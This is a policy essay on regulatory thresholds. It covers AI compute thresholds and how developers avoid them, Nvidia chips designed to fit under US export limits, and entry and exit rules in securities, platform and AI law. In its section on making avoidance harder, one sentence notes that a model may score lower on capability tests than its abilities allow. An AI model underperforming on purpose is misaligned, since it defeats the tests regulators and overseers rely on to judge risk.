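Later that year, Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* replied that a threshold should only decide which models to test, with any restrictions depending on the test results. Without a threshold, a government looking for dangerous abilities would have to require expensive tests of every new model, which would hurt start-ups most. The article also accepts that lawmakers may need to raise the threshold over time and count other kinds of compute.

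The avoidance model adds some support for this reply. If crossing the threshold required only $500,000 of testing, developers would shrink models planned at up to 1.17 times the threshold. If crossing it cost $5 million, they would shrink models planned at up to 1.65 times the threshold. A filter with modest consequences therefore distorts fewer decisions than a tier that imposes every duty at once.

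If a model trained with 10^24 FLOP has dangerous abilities, a rule that only requires testing from 10^25 FLOP will miss it, whether or not the developer was trying to avoid the rule. Transformer expects new dangers to appear first in the models trained with the most compute. That is a reasonable basis for testing those models first, but a weaker one for ignoring smaller models a year or two later, when better methods have reduced the compute needed for the same abilities.

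### Making avoidance harder

Cumulative counting of compute is the simplest defence, and the AI Act already uses it. It prevents a developer from dividing one long training run into stages that each fall below the threshold. It does not help when a technique such as distillation reduces the compute needed, unless the count includes the teacher model's compute.

Lawmakers can also ban deliberate avoidance of a threshold. US banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000, and federal law makes it a crime to split a transaction to evade the report, even if the money came from a legal source. In 1994 the Supreme Court ruled in *Ratzlaf v. United States* that prosecutors had to prove the person knew such splitting was illegal. Congress removed that requirement the same year. Banks must also add together cash transactions on the same day if they know the transactions are by or for the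 same person.

A similar law for AI could forbid developers to divide a project between related companies or to hide a teacher model. It would be much harder to apply to a developer that trains a smaller model. A developer that cuts its compute by a third has used less compute, whereas a customer who splits an $18,000 deposit still deposits the full amount. If compute is a good guide to risk, the smaller model should also be safer, and punishing the developer would make little sense. Proving motive would also be difficult, since saving money is always a plausible reason to use less compute.

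A rule with several criteria is harder to avoid if meeting any one of them triggers it. Casper and colleagues recommend separate thresholds for cost and compute because developers can trade one for the other. For example, generating data by machine instead of paying people to produce it costs less but takes far more computation. By contrast, California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered newly trained models only if they exceeded both 10^26 operations and $100 million, so a developer could have avoided it by staying under either figure.

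A weakness of test-based criteria is that a model may score lower than its real abilities would allow.

Discretionary designation, such as the European Commission's power to add models below 10^25 FLOP to the tier, reduces the reward for staying just below the threshold. If a developer expects a 50% chance of being added, shrinking the model saves only half of K on average, and in the $5 million example the limit falls from 1.65 to 1.42 times the threshold. At a 75% chance, it falls to 1.28. The power has to be credible, so the Commission would need staff who could identify such models and a record of designating them. Developers would also lose some of the predictability that made a fixed number attractive.

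Keeping the threshold secret would stop developers from aiming just below it, but they would still have an incentive to use less compute. Suppose developers know only that the threshold is somewhere between 5 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^25 FLOP, with every point equally likely on a logarithmic scale. In the $5 million example, a developer whose ideal model used 10^25 FLOP would cut its compute by about 9% to lower its chance of exceeding the threshold. Most developers in that range would make a similar cut, whereas a public threshold would lead a smaller group to make much larger cuts.

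The bigger objection to secret thresholds is legal, because it is unfair to fine a company for breaking a duty if it had no way of knowing that the duty applied. Secrecy is easier to defend when crossing the threshold leads only to closer inspection. The US tax authority, for example, does not publish the formula it uses to select returns for audit.

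## Chips designed to fit under export limits

There is little direct evidence that developers shrink their models to avoid compute thresholds, but Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, has twice redesigned chips for the Chinese market to fit under US export limits. Its published specifications show how far below the limits each chip fell.

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) gives the aim as to "limit the PRC's ability to obtain advanced computing chips" for military modernisation and surveillance. The bureau, which is part of the department, required a licence for any chip that reached both of these limits:

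1. A processing performance of 4,800. This is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation.
2. A transfer rate of 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s). This is how fast the chip can exchange data with other chips, not counting its memory.

Most licence applications faced a presumption of denial, so reaching both limits came close to a ban.

Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives a processing performance of 4,992, and its transfer rate is exactly 600 GB/s. The bureau probably chose the limits to cover this chip. But the rule covered only chips that reached both limits, so Nvidia needed to reduce only one figure. It slowed the links between chips without changing processing performance. The resulting A800 came out in November 2022, a month after the rule, and the H800, a version of the newer H100, followed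 in March 2023.

| Chip | Processing performance (limit 4,800) | Transfer rate (limit 600 GB/s) | Licence needed for China in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 GB/s | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 GB/s | No |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 GB/s | Yes |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 GB/s | No |

A setting that the buyer could reverse would not have exempted a chip, because the rule also covered chips "programmable to have" the higher transfer rate.

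Transfer rates matter because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. Suppose H100s spend 80 milliseconds of each training step calculating and 20 milliseconds exchanging data. On H800s, the exchange would take 45 milliseconds, making the whole step a quarter longer. If engineers can get the chips to calculate and exchange data at the same time, the step takes 80 milliseconds on either chip.

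### New measurements in 2023

The bureau revised the rule in October 2023 after learning that some chips outside the controls offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability" (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023). The revised rule dropped the transfer rate as a test (JD Supra, *Commerce Department Strengthens Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Controls*). Any chip with a processing performance of 4,800 or more now required a licence, so the A800 and H800 lost their exemption.

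The bureau also added performance density, which is processing performance divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. It wanted to stop buyers from "simply purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips". A chip of 810 square millimetres with a processing performance of 4,800 has a density of 5.93. Dividing it into three chips, each with a third of the area and a third of the performance, does not lower the density.

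The new rule had two tiers for data-centre chips:

1. A chip needed a licence if its processing performance was at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 with a density of 5.92 or more.
2. A somewhat weaker chip could go to China if the exporter notified the bureau first and it did not object within 25 days. This tier covered a performance of 2,400 to 4,800 with a density of 1.6 to 5.92, and a performance of at least 1,600 with a density of 3.2 to 5.92.

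Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, fell just below the lighter tier, so exporters did not even have to give notice.

| Quantity | Limit the H20 had to stay below | H20 | H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processing performance | 2,400 | 2,368 | 15,832 |
| Performance density | 3.2 | 2.9 | 19.4 |
| Transfer rate | None | 900 GB/s | 900 GB/s |
| Memory bandwidth | None | 4,000 GB/s | 3,350 GB/s |

The H20's processing performance was 1.3% under the limit. Its density was low because Nvidia used a chip as large as the H100, about 814 square millimetres, with much less of its processing power available. A 700-square-millimetre chip with the same performance would have had a density of 3.4 and required notification. The H20 also had the H100's full transfer rate, because the bureau had stopped limiting transfer rates.

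### Why memory bandwidth kept the H20 useful

Memory bandwidth is how fast a chip can read its memory. It matters most for inference, because the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory to produce each token. If a model has 70 billion parameters and each takes one byte, an H20 can read all of them about 57 times a second and an H100 about 48 times.

This simple calculation gives the H20 an advantage of 19%, close to the 20% that IFP, a US think tank, reports for inference. The advantage depends on how many requests the chip handles at once, because the chip can read the parameters once for all of them but must do more arithmetic for each additional request. If only arithmetic and parameter reading are counted, the H20 is faster for up to about 44 simultaneous requests, but with 300 the H100 would be nearly seven times as fast. In long conversations, the H20 would remain faster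 at higher numbers of requests, because these conversations require more reading from memory.

When the bureau first set its limits, its main concern was training, and inference played a small part in developing new models. By early 2025, as IFP explains, developers were using inference to generate training data and to run reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts. Newer models also did much more computation before answering. These changes made the H20 more valuable for advanced AI work, even though the chip and the limits stayed the same.

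### Changes that the numbers did not cause

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, although the limits on individual chips had not changed. Nvidia told investors that the requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its transfer rate or a combination of the two. It said the government was concerned that the chips might be used in Chinese supercomputers.

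A separate rule already prohibited exports for supercomputers above a certain size. IFP had just argued that this rule probably applied to orders from ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent for about 1.3 million H20s, worth over $16 billion. IFP estimated that a data centre could hold about 2,700 of the chips before it counted as a supercomputer, so the buyers would have needed nearly 500 separate data centres to stay within the rule. The calculation makes a breach likely but does not prove what the buyers would have built.

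The US government reversed its position in July 2025, when Nvidia said officials had promised to grant licences for the H20. President Trump later said the government would take 15% of the revenue. Sales hardly recovered, partly because Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the chip. Nvidia reported only about $50 million of H20 sales in the quarter ending in October 2025.

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, which has the same processing performance as the H100 and faster memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) presents the new rule as following from that announcement. The US government would receive 25% of the sales. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) explains that the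 chips had to pass through the United States so that the government could collect its share as a tariff.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on 15 January 2026. It replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a processing performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. Exporters still needed a licence for these chips.

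This time the government chose the chips first and set the limits to fit them. The rule names the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* lists the H200 with a processing performance of 15,832 and memory bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s, and the MI325X with 20,800 and 6,000 GB/s, which puts the AMD chip 1% below the performance limit. The H200 has nearly seven times the processing performance of the H20, which the government had restricted nine months earlier, so a consistently applied performance threshold could not have produced both decisions.

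The new rule makes redesign harder. A chip qualifies only if it was already on sale in the United States when the bureau published the rule, and exporters must explain any change to its specifications. An independent laboratory must also test samples from each shipment. For each chip model, the total processing performance shipped to China may not exceed half the total shipped to US customers. A version sold only in China would have an allowance of zero, so a chip like the H800 would not qualify, even though it has the same processing performance as the H200 and slower memory and links.

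US permission did not immediately lead to many sales. In July 2026 a senior US official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). The first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent under Chinese import licences came in August. US licences reportedly allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

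Sales then rose quickly. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation to China in its latest quarter, but has stopped shipping them and left Chinese data-centre revenue out of its forecast. Colette Kress, then acting chief executive, announced the halt on 17 November 2026, when US approval was still in place and no chip had exceeded an export limit.

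A further rule took effect two days later. It requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres abroad that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It also adds licence requirements for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for some US-owned customers. The bureau had acknowledged the remote access problem in 2023, when it asked cloud companies for advice. Limits on the performance of exported chips cannot solve it, because Chinese companies can rent chips located outside China.

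| Date | Change | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | A800 and H800 need licences | Useful chips had fitted under the limits |
| April 2025 | H20 needs a licence | Concern about supercomputers |
| July 2025 | Officials promise H20 licences | Political decision |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for the H200 | Political decision, followed by new limits |
| November 2026 | Nvidia stops sales of the H200 to China | Company decision |
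| November 2026 | Some foreign data centres need licences | Remote use of chips |

Only the October 2023 change was a direct response to chips designed around the limits. The H20's legal position later changed twice while its processing performance stayed at 2,368, so hysteresis would not have prevented those reversals.

### Buying before a restriction begins

Advance notice gives buyers time to stockpile. Companies had asked for longer preparation periods, and in 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security agreed that longer periods would reduce confusion and improve compliance. But it said delaying the 2022 rule by six months would have let Chinese buyers acquire important chip-making equipment and stockpile parts for supercomputers. It delayed most of the 2023 changes by only 30 days.

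Later events support the bureau's concern. Plans to restrict high-bandwidth memory, a component of advanced AI chips, leaked nearly six months before the restriction began in December 2024. In that time the Chinese company Huawei stockpiled about a year's supply, according to IFP. Huawei also used shell companies to obtain more than two million chip dies, the pieces of silicon that contain a chip's circuits. Those purchases broke existing rules, so a shorter notice period would not have prevented them. IFP estimates that Huawei's stocks might be enough for about a million of its most advanced AI chips.

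Correcting a threshold slowly has a similar effect. The H800 was on sale for nearly seven months before the United States blocked it, and the chips already in China kept working afterwards.

### Failure or intended result

The chips that Nvidia designed for China may show that the export limits failed, or they may be the intended result, since a rule that restricts only the strongest chips allows companies to sell weaker ones.

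The A800 and H800 look like a failure of the export limit. They calculated as fast as the restricted chips, and the bureau changed the rule within a year because chips it did not cover were nearly as good for training. IFP reports that DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models largely on H800s and H20s that it could buy legally. DeepSeek's technical report on V3 describes a cluster of 2,048 H800s and software that let the chips exchange data while they calculated. This is good evidence that skilled engineers could overcome much of the disadvantage of slower links, but it does not show how much sooner DeepSeek could have finished with H100s, or what it could have built with many more chips.

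The H20 fits the second interpretation better. The Bureau of Industry and Security said it had chosen focused controls to protect national security "while not impairing trade for civil applications". The H20 was much weaker than the H100 for training, and a developer would need nearly seven H20s to match the processing performance of one H100. DeepSeek's chief executive said "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem", not money. IFP wanted to stop H20 sales, but it also thinks Chinese companies would probably have developed powerful models much faster with full access to the best US chips.

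The H20 was still a weakness in the rule, because the limits did not cover memory bandwidth, where the chip was strongest. They also applied to each chip rather than to the combined capacity of all the chips sold. The 1.3 million H20s that Chinese companies ordered would have had the processing performance of about 194,000 H100s, but the memory bandwidth of about 1.55 million H100s. Whether that order was an acceptable sale of weaker chips depends mostly on whether the buyers wanted them for training or inference, and the 2023 limits measured only their suitability for training.

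## Rules for entering and leaving a legal tier

The H20's legal status changed twice while the chip stayed the same, so separate thresholds for entry and exit would not have prevented the changes. Separate thresholds can help when the measured quantity rises and falls, and US securities law already uses them in such cases.

### Separate thresholds for US public companies

Companies with publicly traded shares must file regular reports with the SEC, and larger companies have stricter duties. A company's tier depends on its public float, the market value of the shares held by outside investors. Each company calculates its float once a year, as of the last business day of its second fiscal quarter.

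A company with a public float of at least $75 million becomes an "accelerated filer", and one with at least $700 million becomes a "large accelerated filer". Large accelerated filers have 60 days to file their annual report, accelerated filers have 75, and smaller companies have 90. Companies in either accelerated tier must also pay an outside auditor to examine their controls over financial reporting. Under the SEC's *Accelerated Filer and Large Accelerated Filer Definitions* (2020), a company stops being a large accelerated filer only when its float falls below $560 million, and leaves both tiers only below $60 million. Companies with low revenue can be exempt whatever their float.

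The next table tracks an invented company that starts as a large accelerated filer. The last column uses a different rule, under which a company changes tier only after two years in a row on the other side of $700 million.

| Year | Public float | One threshold at $700 million | Exit below $560 million | Two years in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $720 million | Large | Large | Large |
| 2 | $680 million | Not large | Large | Large |
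| 3 | $710 million | Large | Large | Large |
| 4 | $650 million | Not large | Large | Large |
| 5 | $705 million | Large | Large | Large |
| 6 | $550 million | Not large | Not large | Large |
| 7 | $690 million | Not large | Not large | Not large |

With one threshold, the company changes tier five times in seven years. Under either of the other rules it changes once.

The SEC gave several reasons for avoiding frequent changes of tier. Such changes may confuse companies and investors about which rules apply. A company that keeps changing tier has to revise its reporting schedule and reconsider each year whether it needs the auditor's examination, and investors have to reassess how far they can rely on its accounts.

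Before 2020 the exit thresholds were $50 million and $500 million. The SEC decided that these kept more companies in the upper tiers than it intended, so it raised each to 80% of its entry threshold. It had already adopted that figure in 2018 for a category of smaller companies. The SEC described the choice as a balance, because a higher exit threshold would make companies change tiers more often and a lower one would delay changes that ought to happen.

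As a rough calculation, suppose a company's float is $75 million, and its yearly changes have no trend and a standard deviation of 0.4 on a logarithmic scale. After a year, the float has a 50% chance of being below $75 million, a 29% chance of being below $60 million, and a 16% chance of being below $50 million. Under these assumptions, raising the exit threshold from $50 million to $60 million in 2020 nearly doubled the company's chance of leaving the tier after a year, but that chance was still well below the 50% it would be if companies both entered and left at $75 million.

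The SEC applies the same method to revenue. A company with revenue under $100 million and a float under $700 million can count as a "smaller reporting company" and avoid the auditor's examination. But a company that has failed to qualify because its revenue was too high must usually bring it below $80 million before it can use that test. The accounting firm EY had warned that a company could repeatedly lose and regain its status because of when its revenue was recorded, and the SEC answered that the lower threshold should reduce the problem.

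### The 2026 proposal

On 19 May 2026 the SEC proposed replacing the band with the kind of rule in the table's last column. According to Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Streamlined Filer Status Categories and Increased Access to Scaled Disclosure* (2026), the proposal would set one main threshold, at $2 billion. A company would become a large accelerated filer only after two consecutive years at or above the threshold, and would lose that status only after two consecutive years below it. It would also need to have filed reports for at least five years before entering the tier.

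The proposal would also have a company multiply its outside shares by their average closing price over ten trading days, instead of the price on a single day. The averaging should remove most of the effect of one unusual day, while the two-year test deals with longer swings.

The two-year test filters out less than it would if each year's reading were independent. A share price that has fallen does not tend to return to a fixed value, so a company below the threshold this year is likely to be below it next year too. In the no-trend model, a company that starts exactly on the threshold has a 37.5% chance of being below it in both of the next two years, compared with 25% if the readings were independent.

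The rule would also respond more slowly to a collapse. If a company's float fell from $3 billion to $100 million, the company would stay in the upper tier for another year, whereas with an exit threshold at 80% of the entry threshold it would leave at the next annual check. This delay matters less for reporting deadlines than it would for a safety restriction, where a designer would have to consider whom a late change would harm.

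Much of the case for the proposal concerns the level of the threshold. When the SEC created the upper tier in 2005, companies with a float of $700 million or more made up 18% of companies and nearly 95% of the market's value. The threshold has not changed since, and it now covers 35.4% of companies. Dunshee (2026), in *More Big News*, reports that the proposal would reduce this to 19.2%. In 2019 the accounting firm RSM suggested linking the thresholds to inflation, but the SEC's 2020 final rule included no such link. Hysteresis prevented repeated changes of tier, but it did not stop the tier from gradually filling with companies it was not designed for.

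The proposal's 60-day comment period was to begin when the Federal Register published it. The SEC may change the proposal in response to the comments, and the 2020 thresholds apply unless it adopts a final version.

### A full year below the line

The EU's Digital Services Act uses the same threshold for entry and exit, with a waiting period for exit. The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, and services must update their user figures at least every six months. After the European Commission designates a service as a "very large" platform or search engine, the service has four months to comply with extra duties. These include assessing the risks it creates, paying for a yearly independent audit and giving approved researchers access to data. According to the European Commission's *DSA*, the Commission will revoke the designation only if the service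 stays below 45 million users for a full year.

Suppose a designated service reports 47, 44, 46, 43 and 44 million users in successive half-years. A rule that followed each report would change the service's status three times. Under the actual rule, the service stays designated, and the Commission can consider removing the designation only after the fifth report, which is the second in a row below the threshold.

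Some services are close enough to the threshold for this to matter. Roblox, a gaming platform, has 46.6 million users in the EU, according to the European Commission's *List of designated VLOPs and VLOSEs* (updated 6 November 2026). Losing 3.5% of them would put it below the threshold. The professional network LinkedIn has 45.2 million logged-in users, although many more people visit without logging in.

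The Commission designated the adult video site Stripchat in December 2023 and ended the designation on 27 May 2025, after the company requested it. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission opens proceedings against pornographic platforms* confirms that the number of users had stayed below the threshold for an uninterrupted year. The extra duties began four months after the designation and stopped four months after the decision to end it.

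The Commission opened proceedings against Stripchat on the same day it removed the company from the tier, and it published preliminary findings in March 2026. General duties, including some that protect children, apply to platforms of any size.

### When the count itself is in dispute

A year of low user figures proves little if the counting method is wrong. heise online's *Digital Services Act*, a report on adult sites, reports that XVideos's user figure fell from 150 million to 84 million in a year, and then to 31 million in February 2025. The operator said it had found a way to avoid counting people more than once when they browsed in private mode, as it thought almost 40% of its EU users did. The Commission's list of November 2026 gives XVideos 160 million users, and the site is still designated.

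Pornhub reported 26.6 million users at the start of 2025, but the same list puts it above 45 million, "as determined by the Commission". Its owner, Aylo, has argued that the Commission miscounted. Biometric Update's *Adult content sites maneuver to escape VLOP designation under EU's DSA* notes that Pornhub reported a figure below the threshold from the beginning.

Waiting periods and exit thresholds handle temporary errors well, because real changes usually last longer than errors. But a new counting method can lower every later figure by the same proportion. If the Commission had to accept each company's own count, a company could leave the tier by changing its method and waiting a year. For this problem, the Commission's power to reject a count matters at least as much as the length of the wait.

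### ChatGPT's designation

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine and Reddit and Roblox as very large platforms. All three had declared at least 45 million users. They have until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties, which include assessing risks to children, elections and users' mental well-being, according to *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

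Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) reports that by October 2025 OpenAI had disclosed an average of 120.4 million monthly EU users for ChatGPT's search feature, 2.7 times the threshold. The difficult question was whether a service that writes an answer instead of listing links is a search engine, and the article argues that it is. The designation came ten months after the disclosure, so a clear user count did not lead to a quick decision when the legal category was uncertain.

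Removal would take longer still, because ChatGPT would have to lose more than 70% of the 159.1 million users shown on the Commission's list and stay below the threshold for a year. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, expect many questions about the designation to be answered only as the Commission begins to supervise the service.

### Entry and exit under the AI Act

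The AI Act's tier for models with systemic risk needs no exit threshold to prevent flapping, because cumulative training compute cannot fall. The Act instead sets out a procedure, in the European Commission's *Article 52*:

1. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition, or of learning that it will.
2. With the notification, the provider may argue that its model is an exception and does not present systemic risks. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, the model stays in the tier.
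3. The Commission may also designate a model by decision, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts.
4. The provider of a designated model may ask for a reassessment after six months at the earliest. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait at least another six months before it asks again.

The six-month wait works like a dwell time, but it applies to requests rather than to the risk signal. It spares the Commission from reconsidering the same case every few weeks. The provider must also give reasons that have arisen since the decision. To argue only that the original decision was wrong, the provider would have to go to court.

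Under Article 52, a provider can contest the compute presumption with its notification, and later reassessment is available only for models that the Commission has designated. The arguments submitted with the notification are therefore important, but a provider that has to notify during training may know the model's expected compute precisely while knowing very little about its final abilities.

In practice, much of the contact between the European Commission and providers may be less formal. The Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical discussions with providers as the preferred first step, with fines and withdrawals reserved for cases where discussions are not enough.

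### Moving the threshold instead of the signal

A model's legal status can still change if the threshold moves. Under Article 51, the Commission must amend the threshold when necessary for it to "reflect the state of the art". It does this through a delegated act, a kind of secondary law that the European Parliament or the member states can block. If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, any model between the old and new thresholds would lose the presumption at once, unless the Commission made an exception or designated it separately.

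People want to update the figure for different reasons. If the tier is for the most advanced models, the threshold should rise as developers train larger ones, but if it is for models above some fixed level of danger, better algorithms are a reason to lower it. Article 51 mentions algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware, but the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. Reading the tier as one for the most advanced models fits that definition better, though it lets a dangerous model leave the tier just because other developers have built larger ones.

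The number of models above the line has grown quickly. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, counted about 30 publicly available models above 10^25 FLOP in April 2025, and only two above 10^26. They then projected the total compute available for AI, estimated the share that would go into training, and divided that share among models of different sizes following the 2017 to 2023 pattern.

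| Threshold | Models in April 2025 | Median forecast for the end of 2028 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | About 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

In April 2025, a tenfold increase in the threshold would have removed all but two of the 30 models. Under the median forecasts, it would remove only about half by the end of 2028. After a single increase, the Commission would therefore have to decide again in a few years whether to raise the threshold.

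These figures are not a direct count of the models the AI Act covers. Some developers may never offer their models in the EU, and some of the models generate only images or video and so might not count as general-purpose. On the other hand, the dataset includes only notable models, and companies that modify an existing model may have duties of their own.

Kumar and Manning also examined a threshold that moves with the largest training run so far. A threshold covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest would capture a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, instead of a number that grows every year.

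Such a threshold would not cause flapping either, provided the law applied it to existing models as well as new ones. Suppose the largest run so far used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so the threshold is 5 × 10^25. A model trained with 8 × 10^25 FLOP is in the tier. If someone then trains a model with 10^27 FLOP, the threshold rises to 10^26 and the smaller model drops out. It never comes back in, because the record for the largest run can only rise.

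This also preserves some predictability, because a developer that plans to stay below the current threshold can be sure of staying below later ones. But one company's larger training run would release its competitors from their duties, even though their models had become no safer. The regulator would also need to know the size of the largest run reliably, and developers often keep such figures secret.

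### The debate over 10^25

France and Germany have pushed for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Experts including Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. The Commission planned to brief member states in September 2025 and preferred to keep the question separate from its wider effort to simplify digital law.

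The review was still among the Commission's priorities in February 2026, according to an internal note reported in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The Commission had given lower priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk, which is unfortunate, because with a higher compute threshold it would rely more on individual designations based on those criteria.

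In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which covers high-risk systems and AI-generated intimate images, among other things. The amendment left the 10^25 threshold in place, and no revision appears to have followed by early December. Bertuzzi describes the issue as a test of whether the Act can keep up with the market while remaining predictable for companies.

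The Commission has moved more quickly where it had more discretion. It set its guide figure for general-purpose models at 10^23 FLOP, months after proposing a different value in a consultation. Several of its examples of smaller models had come from universities and non-profit groups, and it decided these models were not typical of those the law should cover. But the 10^23 figure is only guidance. A developer can plan around 10^25 with more confidence because it is harder to change.

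The Commission could avoid an abrupt change when raising the threshold by announcing the new one a year in advance, or by keeping existing models in the tier until it had checked them. The second option would create path dependence, since two models with the same compute would have different duties depending on their release dates. That would be easier to defend if the Commission checked the models quickly and assessed what each could do.

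### Revenue tests in California and New York

California and New York both set thresholds for training compute, which cannot fall once a model is trained, and annual revenue, which can. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Covered developers whose annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million are "large frontier developers" and have extra duties, including publishing a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, uses the same two figures and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

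Both revenue tests use revenue from the previous calendar year, and neither law sets a lower threshold for leaving the tier. Suppose a developer has revenue of $510 million in 2026, $490 million in 2027 and $520 million in 2028. It would be a large frontier developer in 2027, not in 2028, and again in 2029. If the exit threshold were 80% of the entry threshold, as in the SEC's rules, the developer would stay in the tier until its annual revenue fell below $400 million.

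| Rule | Signal | A company or model enters | It leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC, large filers since 2020 | Market value of outside shares | At $700 million | Below $560 million |
| SEC, 2026 proposal | The same, with a ten-day average price | After two years at $2 billion or more | After two years below $2 billion |
| Digital Services Act | Monthly users in the EU | At 45 million, by decision | After a full year below |
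| AI Act | Training compute | Above 10^25 FLOP, or by decision | After a successful challenge, a reassessment or a higher threshold |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Revenue in the previous year | Above $500 million | At $500 million or less |

The absence of an exit rule is unlikely to matter for the biggest AI companies, whose revenue is far above the threshold. A full year's revenue is also steadier than a share price on one day, and a developer's status can change at most once a year. The threshold is more likely to cause trouble for a medium-sized developer with uneven sales, or one whose parent company buys or sells a business. Because affiliates' revenue counts, a developer could leave the tier after a change of ownership without changing its models.

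A drop in revenue is also a poor reason to expect less danger. The developer still has the same model, and may be tempted to cut safety work if it is short of money. Lawmakers probably chose revenue to spare small companies the cost of compliance. That is a good reason to set a high threshold for entering the tier, but a weaker reason to release a company that has already written its framework and hired people to maintain it, because another year in the tier costs much less than the first.

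Some duties continue even if a developer's revenue falls. California requires all frontier model developers, whatever their revenue, to publish a report when they release a frontier model and to tell the state about serious safety incidents. From 2027, the state's technology department must recommend any changes to the definitions every year, but only the legislature can make them.

### A restriction with no published threshold

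The US federal government restricted two AI models in June 2026 without using a numerical threshold. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). One of them, Claude Fable 5, had been on general release for three days. The models returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

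This was much faster than the tiers described above. The Commission took ten months to designate ChatGPT after its user count became public, and 17 months passed between Stripchat's designation and its removal. A government that learns of a serious flaw in a model cannot wait for a six-monthly report. Discretion also lets officials act on evidence that no single number measures, such as a newly discovered way around a model's safeguards, and it leaves companies no fixed threshold to stay just below.

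The drawback is that nobody outside the government can tell when a restriction will begin or end. A customer who had built a product on one of the models could not have planned for the withdrawal by watching a score. There was also no published condition for the models' return. Anthropic added a stricter cybersecurity classifier in late June, before Fable 5 came back, but a competitor could not conclude that the same change would be enough for its own model.

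An executive order from the same month called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare considers the result a licensing system in practice and notes that OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A company will often comply with a request if it expects that ignoring it could lead to an order.

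Nothing in the arrangement would prevent flapping, though one withdrawal and one return do not amount to it. The government could restrict the same model again the next day for reasons it need not publish. A law could reduce some of this uncertainty and still let the government act quickly if emergency orders took effect at once but expired after, say, 30 days unless officials renewed them with published reasons. It could also require officials to state, when they issue an order, what the company must fix.

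### Treating equal companies differently

Any rule that depends on a company's history can treat two companies with the same current figures differently. Suppose two companies each have a public float of $400 million and revenue of $90 million. One has always had revenue below $100 million and does not need the auditor's examination. The other had revenue of $101 million last year and must keep paying for the examination, because its revenue has not yet fallen below $80 million. The SEC acknowledges that its rules keep some companies in a tier when they are below that tier's entry threshold.

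This kind of difference made sense for AI agents because an agent that has recently failed a check is more likely to be faulty than one with a clean record. That reasoning hardly applies to companies, since one whose revenue fell to $90 million is not obviously more likely to publish false accounts than one whose revenue rose to $90 million. The better justification is the burden of switching. The company whose revenue rose would have to set up an examination from nothing, while the one whose revenue fell already has an examination in place, and its investors are used to relying on it.

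That justification weakens over time, but a band has no time limit. A company whose float settles at $65 million could remain an accelerated filer for 20 years, while a competitor that has never reached $75 million stays outside the tier. The Digital Services Act avoids this by letting a designated service leave after a full year below 45 million users, even if it stays close to the line. The SEC's proposal would also limit the difference in treatment, because any company that had been below $2 billion for two years would be outside the upper tier.

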